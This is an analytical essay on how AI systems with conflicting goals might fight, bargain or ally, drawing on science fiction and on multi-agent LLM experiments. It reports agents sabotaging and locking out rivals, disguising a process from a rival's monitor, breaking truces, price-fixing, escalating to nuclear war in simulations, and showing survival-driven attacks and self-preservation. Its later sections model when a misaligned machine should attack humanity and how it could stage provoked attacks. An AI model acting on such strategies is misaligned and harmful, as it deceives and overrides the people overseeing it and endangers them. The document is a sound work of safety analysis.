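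The game starts in an ordinary paperclip business. Human supervisors let the AI expand its processors and memory as it earns their trust. The player-maintained Universal Paperclips Wiki lists rewards of 10 units of trust for curing cancer, 12 for world peace and 20 for curing male baldness. With 100 units, the AI can release hypnotic drones and take over the Earth. Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that he always saw these good works as a means to an end, and as something the player would throw away at the first opportunity.

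The AI launches self-replicating probes once it has used up the Earth. The player divides a limited amount of trust among the probes' abilities, such as speed. The more trust the probes have, the more of them stop working for the AI through goal drift, which the game calls "value drift". These drifters begin to attack soon after their number reaches a million. The AI's remaining probes can't fight back until the player buys an upgrade, which becomes available only after the drifters have destroyed some of those probes.

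The outcome of these battles depends heavily on how many machines each side has. According to the formulas in the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Combat*, a basic probe has a 57% chance of surviving a collision with one drifter and a 29% chance against two. With five units of combat skill, one probe destroys a lone drifter in a third of collisions, while two probes together always destroy it. But combat skill uses up trust, so a player who gives the probes more trust to win the war also creates more drifters.

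The game makes the war too easy in one respect, because drifters never copy themselves. According to the wiki, living and dead drifters always add up to the number of probes lost to drift. Suppose loyal probes double in every generation and one in 1,000 then drifts. Drifters that can't reproduce will stay at about 0.2% of the loyal population. If they doubled at the same rate as loyal probes, they would make up about 3.6% of all probes after 37 generations, enough time for one probe to become more than 100 billion. Their share could grow much larger if they also took loyal probes apart for material, as the mutants in Chen and colleagues' model do.

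The drifters make their offer only after the AI has explored the whole universe and turned all its matter into paperclips. Their leader, the Emperor of Drift, admits that they are "quarrelsome and weak" and have lost, but points out that the AI has no matter left and therefore no purpose, while the drifters have too many purposes. They offer the AI exile in a new world, where it can carry on as before, if it leaves them the remains of this one.

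If the player accepts, the game restarts in another universe with a 10% boost to either the demand for paperclips or the AI's creativity. If the player refuses, the AI permanently eliminates value drift, then dismantles its probes, drones, factories and computers to make the last few paperclips. This brings the total to about 3 × 10⁵⁵ and leaves the AI with no copies that could drift.

A real maximiser's choice would depend on exactly how its goal is written. If its utility is the number of paperclips that ever exist, the ones it has already made will count even if they are later destroyed, and a new universe of the same size could double the total. If its own machinery contains a millionth of all matter, it should then accept exile as long as the chance that the offer is genuine is greater than one in a million. But if it counts only the paperclips that exist at the end of time, and expects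 the drifters to take this universe's paperclips apart, exile would at best replace what it gave up, so it should refuse even if it trusts the Emperor completely.

It seems odd that the two sides don't talk earlier. The AI's strategy engine runs tournaments of simple two-player games, and the AI uses the results to find "Pareto optimal solutions to all global conflicts", meaning settlements in which nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. Yet the player can't offer the drifters a galaxy of their own. This may suit the game's purpose. Lantz told VICE that an addictive game lets people experience being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal", and a player in that state is unlikely to wonder what the drifters want.

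### War over tungsten and survival of the simplest

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories become rivals without their goals drifting. They keep producing goods and using up raw materials after a devastating war, and the survivors can't stop them. When the survivors learn that tungsten is scarce, they leave a pile of it where machines from different factories will find it. The machines fight over it, and the factories go to war.

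The factories have much the same design and purpose, but each needs tungsten for its own production. They resemble two paperclip maximisers that each count only the paperclips they make themselves. Splitting the pile would have been better for both than the war that wrecked them. They can communicate, at least with customers. Earlier in the story, when people complain that their milk is "pizzled", a nonsense word, the local factory sends a talking machine to ask what they mean. Nobody seems to have given the factories a similar procedure for dealing with each other, perhaps because their designers never expected them to compete.

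The people hope the war will free them, and for a while the local factory appears dead. When they explore its ruins, they find a hidden level still at work, firing out capsules full of tiny machines that begin to build miniature factories. One character suggests some capsules may even leave the Earth. The people have provoked a destructive conflict between the factories without removing either side's ability to reproduce, so the victory may not last.

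Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, published as a book in 1964, takes place long after a machine war has ended. A spaceship's crew land on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to their sister ship. They discover swarms of tiny metal machines, each harmless on its own and capable of only simple behaviour. When threatened, the machines gather into enormous clouds and produce electromagnetic fields that wipe human memories and disable electronic brains.

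One of the ship's scientists suggests that an alien vessel left self-replicating machines on the planet millions of years ago. They competed with one another, and the small, simple ones outlasted the larger and more intelligent ones. The crew send out their most powerful vehicle, an armoured machine with an antimatter cannon, against a cloud. The cloud scrambles the vehicle's electronic brain, and the crew have to destroy the vehicle when it comes back towards their ship.

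The swarm in Lem's *The Invincible* suggests that better planning might not be enough for an intelligent maximiser to win. Large brains use material and energy, and an enemy can attack them. Simple machines that copy themselves faster and replace their losses easily may survive a long war, even though each one is stupid. But the swarm retains no recognisable trace of its makers' goals. A paperclip maximiser that won by becoming such a swarm would have failed by its own standard, unless its tiny descendants still made paperclips.

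Bargaining theory also doesn't apply to the swarm, because nobody can offer it anything. The ship's navigator, Rohan, eventually concludes that people should leave the planet alone. A paperclip maximiser with no respect for the swarm might decide the same if conquering Regis III would take more resources than the planet would provide.

### Planet killers and the law against them

In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), two kinds of machine fight a deliberate war. A civilisation that people call the Killers has sent self-replicating machines to destroy the Earth. The machines drop a piece of neutronium and a piece of antineutronium, extremely dense forms of matter and antimatter, into the planet's core, where they annihilate each other and blow the Earth apart. Machines sent by other aliens, the Benefactors, arrive too late to save the planet but rescue some of its people.

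In the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), young survivors volunteer to find the Killers and carry out the Benefactors' Law, which requires destroying all intelligences "responsible for or associated with" making self-replicating, destructive machines. They eventually reach a star system where many other intelligent species live. The survivors disagree bitterly about whether its inhabitants are guilty, but they destroy the system.

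The Law threatens people who might launch the machines, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Suppose a civilisation could make its own future 10% more valuable by wiping out potential rivals, but would lose everything if the Benefactors found it. It would gain from launching the machines only if the chance of discovery were below about 9%. However, the Law can't influence anyone who has never heard of it, and people from Earth learn of it only after their planet is gone.

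Because the Law punishes everyone "associated with" the machines, a builder's neighbours have a reason to stop the project. Once the machines are on their way, however, the neighbours can't save themselves by confessing, so they have a reason to help the builder hide. Good intentions are no defence under the Law. Bostrom's well-meaning programmers would be as guilty as the Killers if their paperclip maximiser started to spread through space.

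Bear's destroyers and the more famous Berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's stories are poor examples of mutually alien goals. The Berserkers, weapons left over from a war between two alien races, exist to destroy all life, so living things can't offer them a share of the galaxy in exchange for stopping. This makes them more like a paperclip minimiser, whose goal is the direct opposite of a maximiser's, than like the greenfly.

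### Machines that join forces

In some stories, machines on opposite sides find they have more to gain from each other than from their makers. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer, Colossus, control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection to it. The two begin with simple arithmetic and soon reach mathematics that people can't follow.

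When both governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments give in and restore the connection. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex. The two computers then merge into a single system, which announces that it controls the world.

Colossus and Guardian can merge more easily than a paperclip maximiser and the greenfly could. The American and Soviet governments built them mainly to prevent war, and one system in charge of both arsenals can do that for both sides. The computers don't have to divide any scarce material or decide how much weight each goal should have. Their goals would be opposed if each had been built to win a war for its own country.

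*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes a merger between machines with less in common. Scott Alexander, who had earlier imagined the merger of paperclip and thumbtack AIs, helped to write it. In one of its two endings, the fictional American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent both develop superintelligences with goals their makers didn't want. By 2029, AI has given both countries large numbers of advanced weapons. The AIs help negotiate what looks like a peace treaty, but the real agreement is between the two superintelligences.

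The two AIs create a successor, Consensus-1, that inherits goals from both. In 2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots spread through the solar system. Creating a shared successor is close to a values handshake. The two governments might make this easier, because each has its own reasons to check that the other is keeping the treaty. People could then unknowingly provide the inspections that each AI needs before it trusts the other.

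A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds two more American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 a month behind OpenBrain. Extra rivals could make an agreement easier, because a third AI might check a deal between two others, as in Dai's early proposal for merging. They could also make one less stable, because any two might ally against the third.

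Consensus-1 appears in this scenario too. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes it as enforcing a division of space. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, may use no more than 25% of the resources and another AI, Deep-2, no more than 50%, while markets and other human arrangements distribute the rest. If that is right, the original AIs can keep their separate goals instead of merging them, but they have to trust Consensus-1 to keep enforcing the division.

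### How the stories compare

| Work | Where the rival goal came from | What the machines fight over | Whether they talk | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Paperclips | Value drift in the AI's own probes | Control of a universe of matter | Only after the drifters lose | The AI goes into exile or dismantles itself |
| "Autofac" | Separate factories with the same purpose | Tungsten | Not with each other | The war ruins factories, but one still sends out seeds |
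| *The Invincible* | Selection among abandoned machines | Survival on one planet | No | The simplest machines keep the planet |
| *The Forge of God* and *Anvil of Stars* | Two groups of alien makers | Whether young civilisations survive | They don't settle the war by talking | The Earth is gone, and its survivors destroy a guilty system |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Two rival governments | Nothing, once they are connected | Almost from the start | One system rules the world |
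| *AI 2027* (race ending) | Failed attempts to give AIs the right goals | Control of the future | Secretly | A shared successor replaces both AIs and kills nearly everyone |

The machines that talk early are also the ones that merge. The writers chose both the conversations and the endings, so this isn't evidence that communication prevents war. It does highlight an assumption common in models of bargaining, that each side can recognise the other as an agent and send it a proposal. The factories in "Autofac" could probably have done both if someone had designed them to, but Lem's swarm could not.

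The drifters best fit the idea of mutually alien goals, because they compete with the AI for matter but have nothing against paperclips. They are also the only rivals in the table that offer to divide what is left after a war. By then the AI has turned almost everything into paperclips, so the agreement comes too late to prevent most of the waste.

### What drama tends to distort

Machines that multiply would rarely be evenly matched, although a close contest makes a better story than an easy victory. If two populations both double every year and one starts ten years earlier, the older one will be 1,024 times as large until it runs short of material. Machines from unrelated civilisations could easily differ in age by millions of years. Close rivals are more believable in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the companies work in the same industry at the same time.

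Very unequal machines can still reach a settlement, but a novel about a settlement would have few battles. In the earlier example, where the maximiser didn't know how strong the greenfly were, 30% of meetings led to war. A novelist would naturally choose one of those, so someone who knew about rival machines only from fiction would think they almost always fight.

Fiction also makes the fighting easy to see. In Universal Paperclips, battles appear on the screen as moving dots, and some get stuck in endless loops. Players can name the battles and build a monument to the fallen, which bring the AI "honour". A real maximiser would have no use for a monument unless it led to more paperclips. It might also prefer to win by altering a rival's software or claiming a planet first, so a human witness might not realise there had been a conflict.

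Human characters tend to have more influence in these stories than people probably would in a real conflict between superintelligent machines. A few people with a pile of tungsten start the war in "Autofac", and young people from Earth pass sentence on a whole star system in *Anvil of Stars*. The other ending of *AI 2027* is more realistic about when people can make a difference. A committee votes to slow OpenBrain down, researchers discover what Agent-4 is planning, and the company shuts it down before it can make a treaty with anyone.

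## What present AI systems do when their goals conflict

Researchers can now put rival AI agents into the same small environment and record what happens. Each agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it act, for instance by sending messages or running commands on a computer. It usually gets its goal from a prompt, a few sentences of written instructions.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

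In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in groups of agents by how far the agents' goals overlap and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. To demonstrate it, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Two paperclip maximisers that each value all paperclips, no matter which one makes them, could fail in the same way by sending their ships to the same planet.

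In this classification, conflict is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. This excludes agents with perfectly opposed goals, such as a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser. Costly conflict is slightly narrower, because it requires an alternative that every party prefers. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing between shops.

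For evidence of conflict, Hammond and colleagues pointed to GovSim, a 2024 test in which 15 LLMs managed a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Almost any system of taking turns would have served them all better, but they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, fewer than one in 20,000.

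### Two agents with 20 units of energy

In a starker test of scarcity, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed LLM agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt gave the agents no goal but included the options to share energy or "attack and kill" another agent to take its energy. Preliminary runs with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, produced similar behaviour.

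In the harshest version, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These rates are less precise than they look, because they are all multiples of one sixth and so each probably rests on only six observations, with 83.3% meaning five out of six.

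Masumori and Ikegami's results only weakly support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the stronger models in the test, never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The trials also provide little evidence about whether the agents could have reached a settlement, because neither had anything to gain from one. An agent that stands still can live for about 20 steps on 20 units. If it kills its neighbour and takes everything, it gains about 20 more steps and the neighbour loses as many. If each agent cares only about its own survival, no alternative would be better for both, so a killing doesn't count as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, although it does show a willingness to take from a fixed stock by force.

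Another experiment made an assigned task conflict with survival. The prompt told each agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly, it complied only 33.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpreted the refusals as a survival instinct overriding the task. But an agent that only wanted the treasure would also refuse if it expected to die on the way. It may have been right to expect that, since the agents that went ahead made only about half as much progress as on the safe route. Survival therefore looks more like an instrumental goal here than a final one.

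### Three copies of Claude on one server

Anthropic tested AI agents with conflicting goals that they could negotiate over. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same web service on a shared machine. Each was told to use a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

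Every model soon treated the others' interference as deliberate, and the agents began to sabotage one another. They disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly searched for rival processes and shut them down, and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its version of the service identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

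The researchers sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all of them agreed to a truce; or the conflict was left unsettled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were won by force or left unsettled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, ended in a truce. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out first and reversed the lockout later, so more capable models were not simply gentler.

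The truces came after agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then removed their malicious code, often left written apologies, and asked a person to decide. This fits bargaining theory, in which uncertainty about a rival's goals makes war more likely. It wasn't a controlled test, however, because the researchers didn't tell some agents about their rivals' goals in advance and leave others to find out.

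Some groups of agents resolved their conflicts themselves. A forum post also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes how agents held a tournament to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers handed the project to the agent that had written its version in Rust. Like the lotteries Fearon described, a performance contest can replace a war.

A losing paperclip maximiser would have had a reason to resume fighting after the tournament, unless something bound it to the result. Nothing in the description suggests that these agents were bound. They apparently accepted defeat because finishing the rewrite in a particular language was only a task, and other things they had learned in training, such as not harming colleagues, mattered more to them. The forum post's writer couldn't tell whether the cooperation had emerged by itself or Anthropic had trained for it. If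 Anthropic did train for it, the truces show that a developer can make copies of one model get along, but they are weak evidence of how machines with different developers and nothing in common would behave.

### Vending machines and broken truces

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, LLM agents operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes six runs that included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each agent was instructed to make more money than the others. The agents could email management to report problems, but they always received the same automatic reply, which said that someone might or might not act on the report.

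The agents repeatedly made truces over prices. Opus 5 broke 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned one truce with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, during which both competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

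It also paid out only $8.54 in customer refunds over the six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Breaking promises and ignoring complaints therefore weren't necessary for success, at least against these opponents.

Vending-Bench Arena tells each agent to make more money than its rivals, so the agents' goals are closer to opposed than to mutually alien. An agent told only to make as much money as it can would have no reason to care how much its rivals make, but under this instruction, a $100 loss for the leader helps the agent in second place as much as a $100 gain of its own. Clifton warned that this kind of relative scoring could produce spite. Two such agents would have nothing to negotiate, but when there are three, two of them can still gain at the expense of the third, though each has a strong reason to betray its partner later.

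Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit from selling it. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

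These agreements keep the peace between sellers, but they are collusion at the customers' expense. A seller can profit without its rival failing, so this game is closer to a conflict between mutually alien goals than the other experiment is, and its agents settled quickly. The instructions may not account for the whole difference, since the two experiments also used different models and rules. The sellers' problem was also easy, because their identical costs made equal prices an obvious agreement and no seller could destroy another.

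Behaviour also changes from one version of a model to the next, and not always in the same direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that made less money. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies.

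### Crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had LLMs play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in a territorial crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action had changed.

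| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 7% |

The win–loss records leave out the games that models played against themselves. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, although in each case it had already chosen an extreme action. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate.

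Several games went wrong for the reasons bargaining theory gives. Claude matched its actions to its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which made it look reliable, but at the nuclear level it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was less aggressive than it had announced, and opponents learned that they could safely push it. That reputation misled them when a deadline approached. One turn before the end of a 12-turn game, Claude held almost all the disputed territory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had good information about GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but that didn't show what GPT-5.2 would do when it was about to lose.

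A deadline also means that an agent on its last turn no longer has to consider retaliation, because it doesn't expect to meet its opponent again. This could explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much, but Payne acknowledged that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he couldn't completely separate the effect of time from that of the story. The samples are also small, with GPT-5.2's record without a deadline coming from four games.

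In roughly 650 choices, no model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggested that training might make it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

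A rational maximiser facing a real war would at least consider a small concession, because the bargaining range usually includes some. But the simulation gave the models little reason to make one. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cause the models' alliances to collapse. Every game had a winner, and losing the game was the only consequence for a model whose country was destroyed.

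Older studies found similar behaviour. Hammond and colleagues reported a 2024 simulation in which LLMs ran eight countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. Another 2024 study, described by Payne, compared LLMs with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Without a human comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model is unusually warlike or whether the scenario would push anyone towards war.

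### How alien are the goals?

Present LLMs have much more in common than the paperclip maximiser and the greenfly, which share only a need for matter. Developers train LLMs first on overlapping collections of human writing and then to be useful to people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The more capable models made more consistent choices, and their utility functions were more similar to one another. The researchers thought overlapping training data was the likely cause of this similarity.

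If capable models continue to grow more alike, a conflict between two of them will look less and less like the meeting at the star. But models that give similar answers about which outcomes they prefer can still bargain very differently in a dispute, and models from different developers still seem to have distinct strategic habits. Payne cited his earlier tournament of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when it ruined them, and Claude adapted.

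Similar preferences also don't prevent rivalry if each agent applies them to itself. In the trials with 20 units of energy, GPT-4o faced another instance of GPT-4o. If both preferred to survive, their preferences had the same wording but favoured the survival of different agents.

Copies of an AI system can fail to cooperate even when they make the same choices. Hammond and colleagues described an argument that some decision theorists accept for cooperating with a close copy in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent can assume that the copy will make the same choice, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Anthropic found that its agents were very alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave the same name to their separate lines of work. But in repeated prisoner's dilemmas where the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected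 at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

It can also help agents act together on a large scale. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack in July 2026. Because these agents all came from one developer, their coordination does not show that systems with mutually alien goals would avoid conflict.

Models would come closer to having alien goals if their training, and not just their prompts, gave them unrelated aims. Two companies might produce such models by accident if each trained its own for a long time on a narrow objective, such as profit or speed of construction. If both models started from the same human writing, they would still share a language and ideas about promises, fairness and ownership, which the paperclip maximiser and the greenfly might have to work out from nothing. Experiments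 on models that share these concepts therefore probably make agreement look easier than it would be between machines of separate origin. The gridworld study of POWER avoided this problem by using agents with random rewards and no language, but those agents couldn't negotiate.

### Assigned goals and borrowed stories

An agent prompted to compete can also stop because of something else it learned in training, as the agents that gave up their rewrites did. A maximiser can't set its final goal aside in this way. The experiments could therefore understate how much rival machines would fight, or overstate it if the prompts lead models to play the part of an enemy.

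LLMs have learned from a great deal of fiction and history in which rivals fight. Before one attack on the grid, GPT-4o or another of the models wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." A film character might say much the same. In Payne's games, Gemini invoked the idea that a leader can gain by appearing irrational, which it would have encountered in many accounts of the Cold War. If models learn how machines behave from stories in which machines mostly fight, the models' behaviour isn't independent evidence that those stories are right.

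When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Because GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game, the researchers took its original attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct.

The model may simply be continuing each kind of text in a plausible way, which would explain the difference equally well without any instinct. The first prompt reads like the start of a survival story, in which people act desperately, and the second like the start of a game with a friendly opponent. The result may also be partly luck. If each rate rests on six independent observations and the sentence made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about 8% of the time.

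TechFeed reported that Petersson, of Andon Labs, rejects the idea that models behave badly only because they know nothing is at stake. He argued that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5 had found less deception than in its other recent models, and Andon Labs published its account of the broken truces a few days later. Both could be accurate, because a model may behave differently in a standard safety test than over a year of selling snacks.

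The experiment with the shared server comes closest to real conflict. Anthropic designed it after seeing similar behaviour in actual use. The company and product in the scenario were fictional, but the agents ran ordinary commands on working machines, and those commands locked other agents out. The same commands would lock agents out of a company's live server, whether the agent running them had a final goal of its own or was acting out a familiar story.

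## What rivalry between machines would mean for people

The agents that locked one another out in Anthropic's experiment were working on a server that people owned and could switch off. People may not have that control over rival superintelligences. Rivalry might weaken such machines or reveal their plans, but the machines would fight over power stations and data centres, which could harm the people living around them. Peace between the machines could be even worse if its terms gave people nothing.

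### Striking before rivals appear

The "AGI battle royale" argument suggests that rivalry would expose dangerous machines early. It assumes that most AGIs will be single-minded maximisers with different goals, so each one threatens the others as well as people. A pencil maximiser threatens a paperclip maximiser, and so does the paperclip maximiser's own next version if the developers change its goal from blue paperclips to red ones. Waiting to act lets a machine grow stronger, but it also gives developers time to release new rivals.

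A simple model divides the machine's chance of defeating humanity by the number of machines that would then fight over what is left:

Chance of final success = P(t) / N(t)

P is the chance of defeating humanity after t years. N is the number of machines, all equally likely to win the last war. In the table, P starts at 1% and N at 1. In the middle column, P doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while N grows by half every year. In the last column, P grows by half every year and N doubles.

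| Years of waiting | Machine outgrows its rivals | Rivals outgrow the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

A machine that outgrows its rivals should wait about seven years and attack as soon as it is sure to beat people. One that is falling behind should attack at once, even with a 1% chance of success, because waiting only worsens its prospects. The same is true if its chance starts at 10% or 0.001%. The weakest machines would therefore attack soonest, and people would see a series of failed attacks before they faced a machine that could win.

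Some of those warnings might be staged. A machine that is falling behind could provoke a rival into a limited attack so that frightened governments restrict new AI. If the attack came in the third year, halved the machine's own strength and cut the growth in rivals to 20% a year, the machine's chance of final success would eventually reach about 2%. Waiting until the sixth year to provoke an attack would be too late, and the machine would do better to launch its own attack at the start. Restricting AI after a failed attack could still be wise, but it might protect the machine that arranged the attack.

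The usual objection is that the machines could divide the universe or merge through a values handshake, whereas the model assumes that only one of them can have it. An agreement alone wouldn't remove the machines' reason to hurry, since each newcomer strong enough to fight would also need a share. But machines that pooled their strength could wait until they were sure of beating people, who would then get no warning.

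Such an alliance might not last. In one version of the payoffs, two machines that both wait get 50 each. A machine that betrays a waiting partner gets 51 and leaves the partner with 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Betrayal gives a machine more whatever its partner does, but only one point more if the partner is loyal. If betraying a loyal partner brought 49 instead, two loyal machines would have no reason to change. Machines that could inspect each other's code might easily remove such a small incentive, so people shouldn't count on the alliance collapsing. Failed attacks seem most likely from weak systems, or from systems that developers are about to replace, because these have the least time to find allies.

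### People as allies in a balance of power

Rivals might also deter one another from attacking for a long time. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares artificial superintelligences (ASIs) to nuclear powers, which have avoided nuclear war because each could destroy the other. An ASI that tried to dominate the world would expect the others to oppose and perhaps destroy it, so having many ASIs would be safer than one.

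If ten equal machines share the world's resources, each has a tenth to lose. A machine that cares only about its expected share should then try to dominate only if its chance of beating the other nine is above 10%. This protects the machines from one another, but it protects people only where an attack on them also threatens other machines. If one machine planned to shut down the electricity grid, its rivals might help people stop it because they need electricity too. They would not have that reason to object if it took over farmland and left every data centre running.

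People would have more influence if their support could decide a contest between machines. Suppose two machines have strengths of 48 and 42, and people have a strength of 10. The weaker machine would win if people joined it, so both machines have a reason to make people an offer. If both machines then double in strength and people don't, the ratio between the machines stays the same, but the gap grows to 12, so people can no longer change the result and lose their bargaining power.

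Some AIs might also side with people because they care about them somewhat. A comment on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts that this shared concern would make such AIs a natural coalition. AIs with unrelated goals would ally against them only out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War.

Whether people would benefit from having many different AIs depends on whether developers know how to make at least some of them care about people. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares granted that if people could make one AI in ten good, they could perhaps get a tenth of the universe by making a great many different AIs. But making many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them are good, because a hundred AIs could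 fail together if their developers all used similar methods with the same flaw.

A friendly machine might also struggle to protect anyone without taking control itself. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* pointed out that an AI guarding a house can't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off its power or burn out its processor with a laser. It would have to watch and control a large part of the world, possibly all of it. People on Earth are too close together to have the advantage that distance gives defenders between galaxies.

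Even a lasting balance between AIs might leave few resources for people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers both a fairly stable mixture of competing and cooperating AIs and a population of AIs that copy themselves until resources can support no more of them, which is known as the Malthusian limit. If AIs used 1% of the world's electricity and doubled their use every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. They could crowd people out without violence by outbidding them for energy.

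### A settlement without people

Yudkowsky and Soares expected any peace among AIs to exclude people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the supplement, they first questioned whether there would be several comparable AIs. One AI might dominate the rest through a breakthrough, or several might build a joint successor. But if many AIs did coexist and needed property rights, they could recognise one another's property without recognising anyone else's. Two AIs that agree on what each owns would have no need to treat most of the Earth as people's property if people could offer little resistance.

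An AI could be scrupulous with other AIs and still take whatever it liked from people. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that this need not frighten its trading partners, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. People could not take part in a deal made in either way, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

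The supplement also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, which they make by running across a board marked with options. Nobody could predict when or how the arrangement would end, but the humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. This is a good argument that laws alone can't preserve an extreme mismatch between ownership and ability. It applies less to the period before the mismatch becomes extreme, because people, unlike the mice, build the more capable party and control its electricity supply. They could use that control to bargain while they still have it.

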